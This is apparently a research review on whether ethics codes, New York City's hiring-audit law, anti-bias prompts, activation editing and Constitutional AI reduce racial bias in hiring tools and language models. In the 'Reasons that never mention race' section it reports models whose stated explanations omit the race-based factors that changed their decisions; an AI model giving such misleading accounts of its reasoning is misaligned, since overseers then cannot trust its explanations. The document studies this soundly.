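McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the effect of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code in an experiment with 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed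 them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the other half only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes, which were short descriptions of ethical problems at work. For each one, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most vignettes came from questions programmers posted online about topics such as collecting users' data, intellectual property and honesty towards customers. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pollute less whenever it detected an emissions test.

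The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not. The researchers tracked whether students had looked at the material, and excluding two who had barely done so did not change the result.

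The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), is stronger than this evidence supports, because the groups were small. With groups of 49 and 56 and opinion on a vignette about evenly split, a standard test is likely to detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more. Correcting for 11 vignettes makes detection harder still. A code that changed one decision in ten would be worthwhile, but this experiment would probably have failed to detect it.

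The control group had heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tests only what the ACM's text adds to such a general statement. Participants reported what they would do, with no manager to enforce the code and nothing at stake. None of the vignettes was about racial bias. Most developers probably already have a view on cheating in an emissions test, but many may never have asked whether a label means the same thing for every race, so a code that told them to check might teach them something.

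Results from other occupations are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies that found fewer unethical decisions when a code was present and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two.

Knowing about a real case may matter more than reading a principle. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing to write it. But the researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

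### What people in AI teams report

Interviews show better how companies work on fairness, though they can't measure the effect of that work. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed another 267. Many teams had no fairness measure to monitor, and some learned of serious problems only when customers complained. Teams usually tried to fix fairness problems through their data.

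For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people about ethics work in technology companies. Staff who raised ethical concerns struggled to get them prioritised in organisations built around product launches. They also found ethics hard to express in the numbers their managers used, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. These accounts fit Frimpong's idea of sincere reviewers without power better than the idea that companies publish codes in bad faith.

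A team without a fairness measure can't tell whether it is following its own code. A law that requires someone to calculate fairness figures should therefore help, even if it does nothing else.

### New York City's compulsory audit

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by race, sex and the two combined. The employer must publish a summary on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants may ask for another form of assessment, but this law does not oblige the employer to provide one. Fines range from $500 to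 $1,500 per violation per day.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law's supporters expected bad publicity, applicants' choices and the risk of a federal discrimination case to push employers towards fairer tools.

The law also covers fewer tools than it might seem to. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets the definition. The vendor that built the program usually has no duties under the law.

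In autumn 2023 Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but only for applicants to its New York jobs.

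### What the published audits show

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that the students found were below 0.8. But employers decide what to publish, and they may leave out low ratios because publishing them is risky. In a related study, people who worked for auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios in two categories, but Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

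The law may encourage this. Publishing a low ratio is legal under the city's rules, but anyone who wants to sue under Title VII could use it as evidence. A lawyer might reasonably conclude that the city's fine for not publishing is the smaller risk.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. That share is much higher than nine in 386, but one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the White rate.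 The others showed no clear pattern.

Even good audit results are uncertain, because applicants don't have to state their race. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White rate is 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not give their race. If all 40 were Black, the ratio would be 0.64 if the tool rejected them all (45 of 140 selected) and 1.21 if it passed them all (85 of 140).

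Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the real audits. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same racial mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The true number is unknown because 83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included.

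If an employer has too little data of its own, the law allows an audit to use test data instead of real applicants' data, and 16% of the reports did so. At least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, which will give roughly equal scores for every race even if the tool's scores for real applicants differ by race.

The best evidence that the law reduces bias would be an improvement from one year's audit to the next. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the follow-ups seemed to use data from the same period as the year before. Others used newer data, but without a version number, readers can't tell whether the vendor had changed the tool. After more than a year of audits, there was no good evidence on whether any of these tools had become less biased.

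### How the city enforced the law

Munn's charge that principles are toothless could also apply to a law that nobody enforces. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144 during the law's first two years. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

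The department had checked the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department had not followed its own written procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

The city's enforcement agency mostly waited for complaints, and few could reach it. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the test calls to the wrong place. Complaints are also a poor way to detect bias in hiring tools, because a rejected applicant sees only the decision about them.

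The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has since become more active generally. In November 2026, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The warning covers all of the department's work, of which hiring software is a small part. Stricter enforcement could produce more and better audits, but the department would still have no minimum ratio to enforce.

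### Four million real applications

An honest audit can miss bias if it pools data that should be analysed separately. Local Law 144 lets auditors pool applicants from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a tool screens 100 Black and 100 White applicants for one employer's warehouse jobs, and the same numbers for another employer's finance jobs. It passes 80 Black and 60 White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 20 Black and 40 White applicants for the finance jobs. In the pooled data, it passed 100 of 200 applicants in each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. For the finance jobs alone, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.5.

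*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a milder form of this in real decisions. The researchers obtained the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions. The company had no right to change or veto the research.

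Applicants to these employers played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The training label therefore showed who already worked for the employer. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5. Employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

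The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. The pooled ratios in the table are calculated from the selection rates.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
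|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every group passes the four-fifths rule in the pooled data, as the company's own researchers had reported earlier, but some individual positions show an adverse impact on Black or Asian applicants. The positions with an adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. For Asian applicants, the figures were 14.7% and 18.5%. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group for those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

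The gaps also varied by occupation. Black applicants faced adverse impact in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions and 3.1% of sales positions.

Pymetrics accepted the four-fifths rule as the relevant standard and tried to remove bias from each model before releasing it. Outside researchers, whom it had paid, inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint for this purpose. The games did not ask about race, and there were no names or addresses to act as proxies. A sizeable minority of positions still failed the four-fifths test, even though this was about as favourable a case for a voluntary commitment as one could ask for.

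But the study can't show how large the gaps would have been without the company's efforts, and they may well have been larger. The researchers also didn't have human recruiters judge the same applicants, so Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, their own summary, goes too far in saying that the tools increase racial bias.

Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. A low impact ratio is enough to start an investigation under Title VII, but it doesn't establish that the employer broke the law or that a fairer model was available. Only 40% of applicants stated their race, which left too few to test for many positions. The researchers think they have therefore underestimated the problem.

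The records end before Local Law 144 took effect, so they cannot be used to test the law's effects. Based on these records, the researchers recommend improving the law by having auditors calculate impact ratios separately for each position, whereas the city's worked example appears to merge all the data.

### Naming the companies

Outsiders can also test a product without the company's help and name the company when they publish the results. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The study used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled by skin type and gender. Microsoft's program made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. The other two companies' programs each misclassified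 more than 34% of darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs and added systems from Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
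| IBM | yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | no | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | no | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had released new versions and cut their errors sharply. Amazon and Kairos, which that study had not named, had error rates close to those the three had started with, although neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

This is the clearest case in which outside pressure preceded a measured fall in bias, but it wasn't an experiment. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the companies at random, and without earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos we can't say how much those two had improved over the same period. The named companies also knew which kind of photograph the researchers had used, so their programs may have improved less on other faces. Still, a fall from 34.5% to 4.1% in about a year is hard to attribute to ordinary progress when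 two competitors were still above 20%.

The result fits both views of guidelines. No code of ethics or law required the companies to act. They looked for the cause because a specific figure had been published under their names, and they dealt with that cause by changing the data and the design. Microsoft, for example, said that it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier.

The test was also unusually easy to run and act on. Each photograph had a correct answer, anyone could buy access to the programs, and fixing the errors made the product better for paying customers. An outsider can't so easily send thousands of applicants through a hiring tool, and nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

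### A legal duty to examine the data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include software for recruiting, promoting and dismissing workers. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them.

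One clause addresses the fault in the health insurer's system, which predicted spending instead of need. It requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. An insurer that had to write "spending represents need" in a document for regulators might notice that this was false for Black patients, or it might write the sentence without questioning it. The article requires developers to examine their data but lets them judge what counts as representative or appropriate, so its effect depends heavily on technical standards and on regulators who ask for evidence.

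Developers need data on ethnic origin to find racial bias, but European law generally restricts its use. Article 10 also allows them to process such data to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough, under strict conditions on security and deletion.

There is no evidence yet about the article's effects. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date when the duties for hiring systems begin, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. By December 2026, companies would have had four months' experience of the article under the original timetable, but none under the proposed one.

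### Federal retreat and new state laws in the United States

By contrast, the US federal government has moved against disparate-impact liability. A 2025 executive order directed scrutiny at it, and a Justice Department opinion in June 2026 challenged it in employment law. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* reports that the department also accused the EEOC of violating civil rights law through its guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC's proposal to withdraw the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

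Legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the text and purpose of Title VII, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026).

The dispute matters for audit laws because much of their effect depends on federal law. The four-fifths rule comes from the guidelines that the EEOC proposes to withdraw. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark of its own, so an employer's main reason to worry about a low ratio has been the risk of an EEOC investigation or a private lawsuit. If that risk shrinks, employers may be more willing to publish bad results but have less reason to act on them.

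Some states are adding their own rules. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to start in February 2026, but the legislature voted in August 2025 to delay it. There is no body of evidence on its effects like that for Local Law 144. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for California employers.

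Illinois has gone further than New York City in one respect, because its law covers the results of using AI, while New York's requires only a published audit. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for race and other protected characteristics. An employer could comply with that rule and still leave other proxies, such as colleges, in its data.

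## Do anti-bias instructions work when a model is used?

Anti-bias instructions are the most direct test of what a written rule can do alone, because they are given to the trained model itself, while codes and laws work through people. Early results were encouraging, but results from later tests with more realistic job applications were much less so.

### Early successes

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They asked each question in three ways: alone, with an instruction to avoid bias, and with the instruction plus a step in which the model first wrote out how it could avoid bias.

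Some questions came from BBQ, the test with an "unknown" option. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab by phone, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The text doesn't include the answer, so "unknown" is correct. Without an instruction, the larger models relied more on stereotypes than the smaller ones. In the largest model, the instruction alone cut the bias score by about 43%, and the instruction and written reasoning together cut it by about 84%.

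These figures combine nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and religion. The score for race was already fairly low without an instruction, so the 84% figure is weak evidence about racial bias in particular.

In another experiment, a law professor asked the model whether to admit a student to a popular class, giving the student's race, sex, test score and grades. Ganguli and colleagues changed only the race. Without an instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical White one. With the instruction and written reasoning, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. This is overcorrection, because the instruction was that recommendations should in no way depend on race. Ganguli and colleagues note, however, that some people might want such a result to make up for past injustice, where the law allows it.

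The effect also depended on how long the model had trained on human feedback. With the instruction but no written reasoning, the largest model disadvantaged Black students by 15 points after 50 training steps, treated both groups about equally after 600, and favoured Black students by 10 points after 1,000. A company that tests an instruction on one version of a model can't assume it will work on the next.

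Ganguli and colleagues never defined bias for the models or told them how they would measure it. They suggest the models had learned the concept from ordinary text, which contains prejudice but also examples of people identifying and correcting it. This is a good argument for written principles, because a model may have learned what a principle against bias means from the same data that made it biased.

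### Seventy kinds of decision

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested a wider range of instructions on Claude 2.0 in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). They used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to grant a visa or approve a loan, and varied the person's age, gender and race to make 9,450 prompts. Without any of these instructions, Claude favoured women and non-white people and disadvantaged people over 60. When the prompts used names instead of stating race, the racial effect was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant for Black names.

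The effect was measured in log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of a "yes". A score of 1.0 would raise a 50% chance of a "yes" to 73%. One of the most successful instructions told Claude that discrimination was illegal, and another told it to decide as if it had seen a profile without the protected characteristics. These brought the average score down to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The average covers age and gender as well as race.

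A model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues checked how closely the new decisions followed the old ones. They found a correlation of about 92%. The instructions had removed most of the discrimination without changing the decisions much otherwise. But each case was a single paragraph, and Tamkin and colleagues warned that longer documents, such as résumés, might give different results.

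### Small models that accept or reject everyone

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that instructions could make bias worse. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applications to universities and employers, using names to suggest race. Gemma admitted 26% more White than Black applicants to university.

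The bias score measures how much a model's decisions on the same qualifications vary between Asian, Black, Latino and White names. It is 0 if race never matters and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two. In the hiring task, telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its score from 8.6 to 20.3 and lowered its acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. Telling it that it was "very important" that race and other characteristics not influence the decision lowered its score to 0, but only because Gemma then rejected everybody. By contrast, telling LLaMA not to discriminate cut its score from 26.8 to 1.8, and it accepted almost everybody.

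Nguyen and Tan chose prompts on which the models showed bias because they wanted to study where that bias came from. With other prompts, models sometimes accepted everyone, rejected everyone or showed no bias. The results are a reason to be cautious about small models and about reading a low bias score as success, but they don't show how often instructions fail in general.

### Company details and strict selection

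The failure in Karvonen and Marks is harder to dismiss, because it included leading commercial models and used instructions that had worked in simpler tests. They gave the models résumés from information technology workers and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues against discriminating in either direction
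- a request to check for hidden assumptions
- several paragraphs on neutrality and equal opportunity

In the simple version, the racial gaps were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added job locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's public careers page. The table shows the average gap over the four instructions, calculated from their published results. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the model favoured Black candidates. The last column shows the effect of editing the model's internal signals for race and gender, which they could do only with models whose weights are public.

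| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and edited signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.2 | 8.9 | not tested |

The models also favoured women, usually by a smaller margin. Under some individual instructions, the racial gap was larger than these averages. When told to check for hidden assumptions, Mistral accepted 51% of Black candidates and 36% of White candidates with the same résumés.

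The experiment shows that substantial bias can remain despite an instruction, which a company needs to know before relying on one. But every prompt included an instruction, so we can't tell how much the instructions changed the gaps, if at all.

Part of the change may come from stricter selection. If a model accepts nearly everyone, race can make little difference, and in the simple test Mistral accepted 87% of candidates and Gemma-2 95%. With Meta's details, Mistral accepted only 40%. But stricter selection can't be the whole explanation, because with the warning against discrimination in either direction, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell only from 69% to 61%, while the gap grew from 0.5 to 7.1 points.

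Karvonen and Marks also tested whether Meta's own language caused the gap, since its page included passages on the need for people from varied backgrounds. When they removed those passages, the gap in the three commercial models stayed about the same. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in favour of Black candidates.

In another test, the résumés were anonymous but mentioned an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of about 8 points. Removing names did not prevent this bias because the college was a proxy for race.

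### Reasons that never mention race

When Karvonen and Marks asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a short explanation before each decision, the gap with Meta's details nearly vanished. It returned, at about 7 points, when the prompt added that there were over 200 applicants for 10 interviews and that only the top 10% should pass. Under the same strict conditions, with the instruction about hidden assumptions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White candidates. The gap was only about 6 points, but White candidates were accepted at half the rate of Black candidates, an impact ratio of 0.5.

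Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for references to race or gender, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

In one case, Claude accepted a candidate called Tamika Williams and rejected one called Todd Baker with the same résumé, which showed about twenty years' experience, mostly in the military. Claude judged that Williams's skills would transfer to a private company, but counted Baker's lack of experience at a modern technology company against him. As with the teams of medical models, each explanation looks reasonable on its own, so asking a model for its reasons is a poor way to check whether it has obeyed an anti-bias instruction.

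### Editing a model's internal signals for race

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race at all. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can treat such a list as a point in space and look for a direction in which the points for Black and White people differ. The method has four steps, which they carried out at every layer:

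1. Run the model on short invented cases about Black and White people, taken from the data of Tamkin and colleagues, and calculate the average activation for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by how much it usually varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Measure how far along *u* each group's average lies, and call the midpoint *b*.
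4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every activation along *u* until it lies at *b*.

For an activation *v*, the last step is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v*·*u* is the position of *v* along *u*. Karvonen and Marks made the same correction for gender.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with three shows how this works. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *b* = 2. Suppose the White version of a résumé gives the activation (1, 3, 5), which lies at 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3 along *u*. This is 1 more than *b*, so the method subtracts *u* once and gets (0.4, 2.2, 5). Suppose the Black version gives (−0.2, 1.4, 5), which lies at 1. This is 1 less than *b*, so the method adds *u* once and also gets (0.4, 2.2, 5). The two activations are now the same, and the third number, which might represent experience, hasn't changed. In a real model the match is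 less exact, because the two activations also differ in other directions.

The editing brought the average racial gap below 2.5 points in every setting tested. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned only a college, even though the direction came from cases unrelated to colleges. This suggests that the models had treated the college partly as a sign of race, not only of academic quality.

The models mostly lost little general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder method, which set the position along *u* to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

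Editing also changed how many candidates some models accepted. Karvonen and Marks say this mainly reflects the correction of bias, but that doesn't fit Gemma-3 12B very well. With the legal reminder and Meta's details, it accepted 43% of White and 56% of Black candidates before editing, and 72% and 73% after. Closing the gap did not require raising both rates so much, so the edit must have affected something besides race.

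It's also unclear how well one edit works across different kinds of prompts. Nguyen and Tan used a related method, replacing the part of the activation that represented race with its average over all races. This cut Gemma 2B's bias score for university admissions from 13.5 to 5.8 and slightly raised its acceptance rate. When they applied the same edit to applications formatted as bulleted lists, acceptance fell by 37 points. Karvonen and Marks's edits transferred better, from short invented cases to real résumés, but they used larger models and a different technique.

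Such editing changes the model's design, and its success fits the view that bias comes from data and design better than the view that a rule is enough to remove it. It may also help explain why instructions are fragile. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that models could make fair mortgage decisions while still representing applicants' demographic groups internally. If an instruction leaves those representations in place, a different prompt might let them influence decisions again. The study looked only at mortgages and did not establish how training had produced the fair decisions.

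### Hiding race instead of forbidding its use

A company that rents a commercial model can't edit its activations, but it can control what information the model receives. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor adapted 65 of the decisions from Tamkin and colleagues and compared each answer with the model's answer to the same decision with race and gender left out. They tested GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

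Both models still favoured Black people when told not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know either, although these instructions reduced the differences between groups. The instructions also moved the answers further from those the models gave when they didn't know race and gender. For GPT-4.1, the average distance from those answers was 3.9 in log-odds without an instruction, 4.9 when it was told not to discriminate, and 9.2 when it was asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender.

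An instruction can shrink the differences between groups while moving a model's decisions further from those it would make without knowing a person's race, because it can change the answers for everyone. Suppose the model would say yes with a probability of 50% if it didn't know the person's race. If an instruction makes it say yes with a probability of 80% for every race, there is no racial gap, but the probability is still 30 percentage points higher than it would be without that knowledge. Tamkin and colleagues could not have detected this because they compared the new decisions with the original ones, which may have been biased.

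Christian and Mazor then let the models send a fresh copy of themselves a version of the question with race and gender removed. When the researchers supplied the copy's answer, both models usually followed it, and no significant bias towards any group remained. But the models didn't reliably use the copy on their own. GPT-4.1 consulted it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, but almost never when told not to discriminate, evidently because only the first instruction suggested a procedure.

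The method has the same limit as deleting race from the application, because a copy of the model that still receives the name of a college may be biased by it.

### Why the results conflict

Model size probably explains some of the failures. Ganguli and colleagues found that instructions began to work reliably at about 22 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's models had 2 and 3 billion. Models that small may react to words such as "discriminate" or "illegal" without applying the rule. But size can't explain why instructions left gaps of 7 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

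For those models, the added detail is the best-supported explanation, because Karvonen and Marks changed the setting but kept the models and instructions the same. But what they call realism combines several changes. The prompt became longer, the standard for acceptance often rose, and the company's values gave the model more ways to justify either decision. The position of the instruction may matter too. Karvonen and Marks put it before the company's description and the résumé, whereas Tamkin and colleagues put theirs at the end, next to the decision. Moving the instruction would be an easy way to test this.

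Wording also matters, but a company couldn't tell in advance which instruction would work best. With Meta's details, each of the four instructions gave the smallest racial gap in at least one of the seven models. The legal reminder did best with GPT-4o (1.3 points) but left a gap of 11.3 points in Claude Sonnet 4. Some of this variation must be chance, since there were only about 110 résumés.

The direction of the original bias might matter as well. An instruction that makes a model more careful towards Black people will reduce the gap if the model disadvantages them, but widen it if the model already favours them. This would explain the law school result, and why a warning about stereotypes usually increased the gap in the teams of medical models, which already gave Black patients more urgent triage. But instructions don't always widen a gap of this kind. Claude 2.0 initially favoured non-white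 people, and the instructions tested by Tamkin and colleagues reduced that bias.

The direction of bias can also vary with the model and the task, so an instruction cannot correct for one fixed direction. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap in hiring reversed between older and newer models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found that five mostly older models estimated higher average salaries for men than for women with the same work history, whereas the models in Karvonen and Marks favoured women for interviews. Part of the salary gap arose because the male and female profiles used different adjectives. Differences by race were less consistent between models.

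### Newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Karvonen and Marks's experiment on models released in 2026. The closest study on hiring is Vohra and Ravikiran's, in which five recent models shortlisted 56% of candidates with a racial gap of only 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An anti-bias instruction would have almost nothing to correct in such models. But the study's prompts contained no anti-bias instruction, and they were short, like the simple prompts on which the older models had also done well.

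Recent models' advice can still depend strongly on a person's identity. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for advice on pay and prices in India, changing only one detail, such as the person's caste, religion or region. The figures the models gave differed by 20.2% on average, with 19.0% for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The test did not include race, and it stated each person's identity outright, which may affect the advice more than suggesting it through a name.

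Two other studies found that instructions helped. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) looked at models that grade the work of call-centre staff. In an exploratory test, fairness instructions reduced the measured unfairness of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but Claude 3.5 Haiku got slightly worse on one measure. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) found that instructions made recommendations fairer overall, but sometimes tailored them too closely to one group, for example by recommending news about women's empowerment.

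## Does training a model on written principles reduce bias?

An anti-bias instruction affects only the prompts that include it, but developers can also train a model on written principles. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method.

### How Constitutional AI turns a principle into training data

Bai and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, started with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They used it to train a new model in eight steps:

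1. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer.
2. It receives its own answer together with a principle, and criticises the answer.
3. It rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times for each prompt, each time with a randomly chosen principle.
4. The developers train a base model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful answers.
5. The resulting model writes two new answers to each prompt.
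6. Another model, the feedback model, reads both answers and a principle, and judges which answer fits the principle better.
7. The developers use these judgements, along with people's judgements of helpfulness, to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
8. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights of the model from step 4 so that its answers score higher.

The only human guidance about harm in this training was 16 principles for rewriting answers, another 16 for comparing them, and a few worked examples, with nobody labelling any answers as harmful.

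In an invented example, a user says that a Black family and a White family have moved in next door, and asks which is more likely to play loud music at night. The model answers that it is probably the Black family. Following one of the real principles, the model then discusses whether its answer is insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate. It criticises itself for guessing a family's habits from its race, and rewrites the answer to say that nothing in the question shows which family is louder. The new answer is added to the training data.

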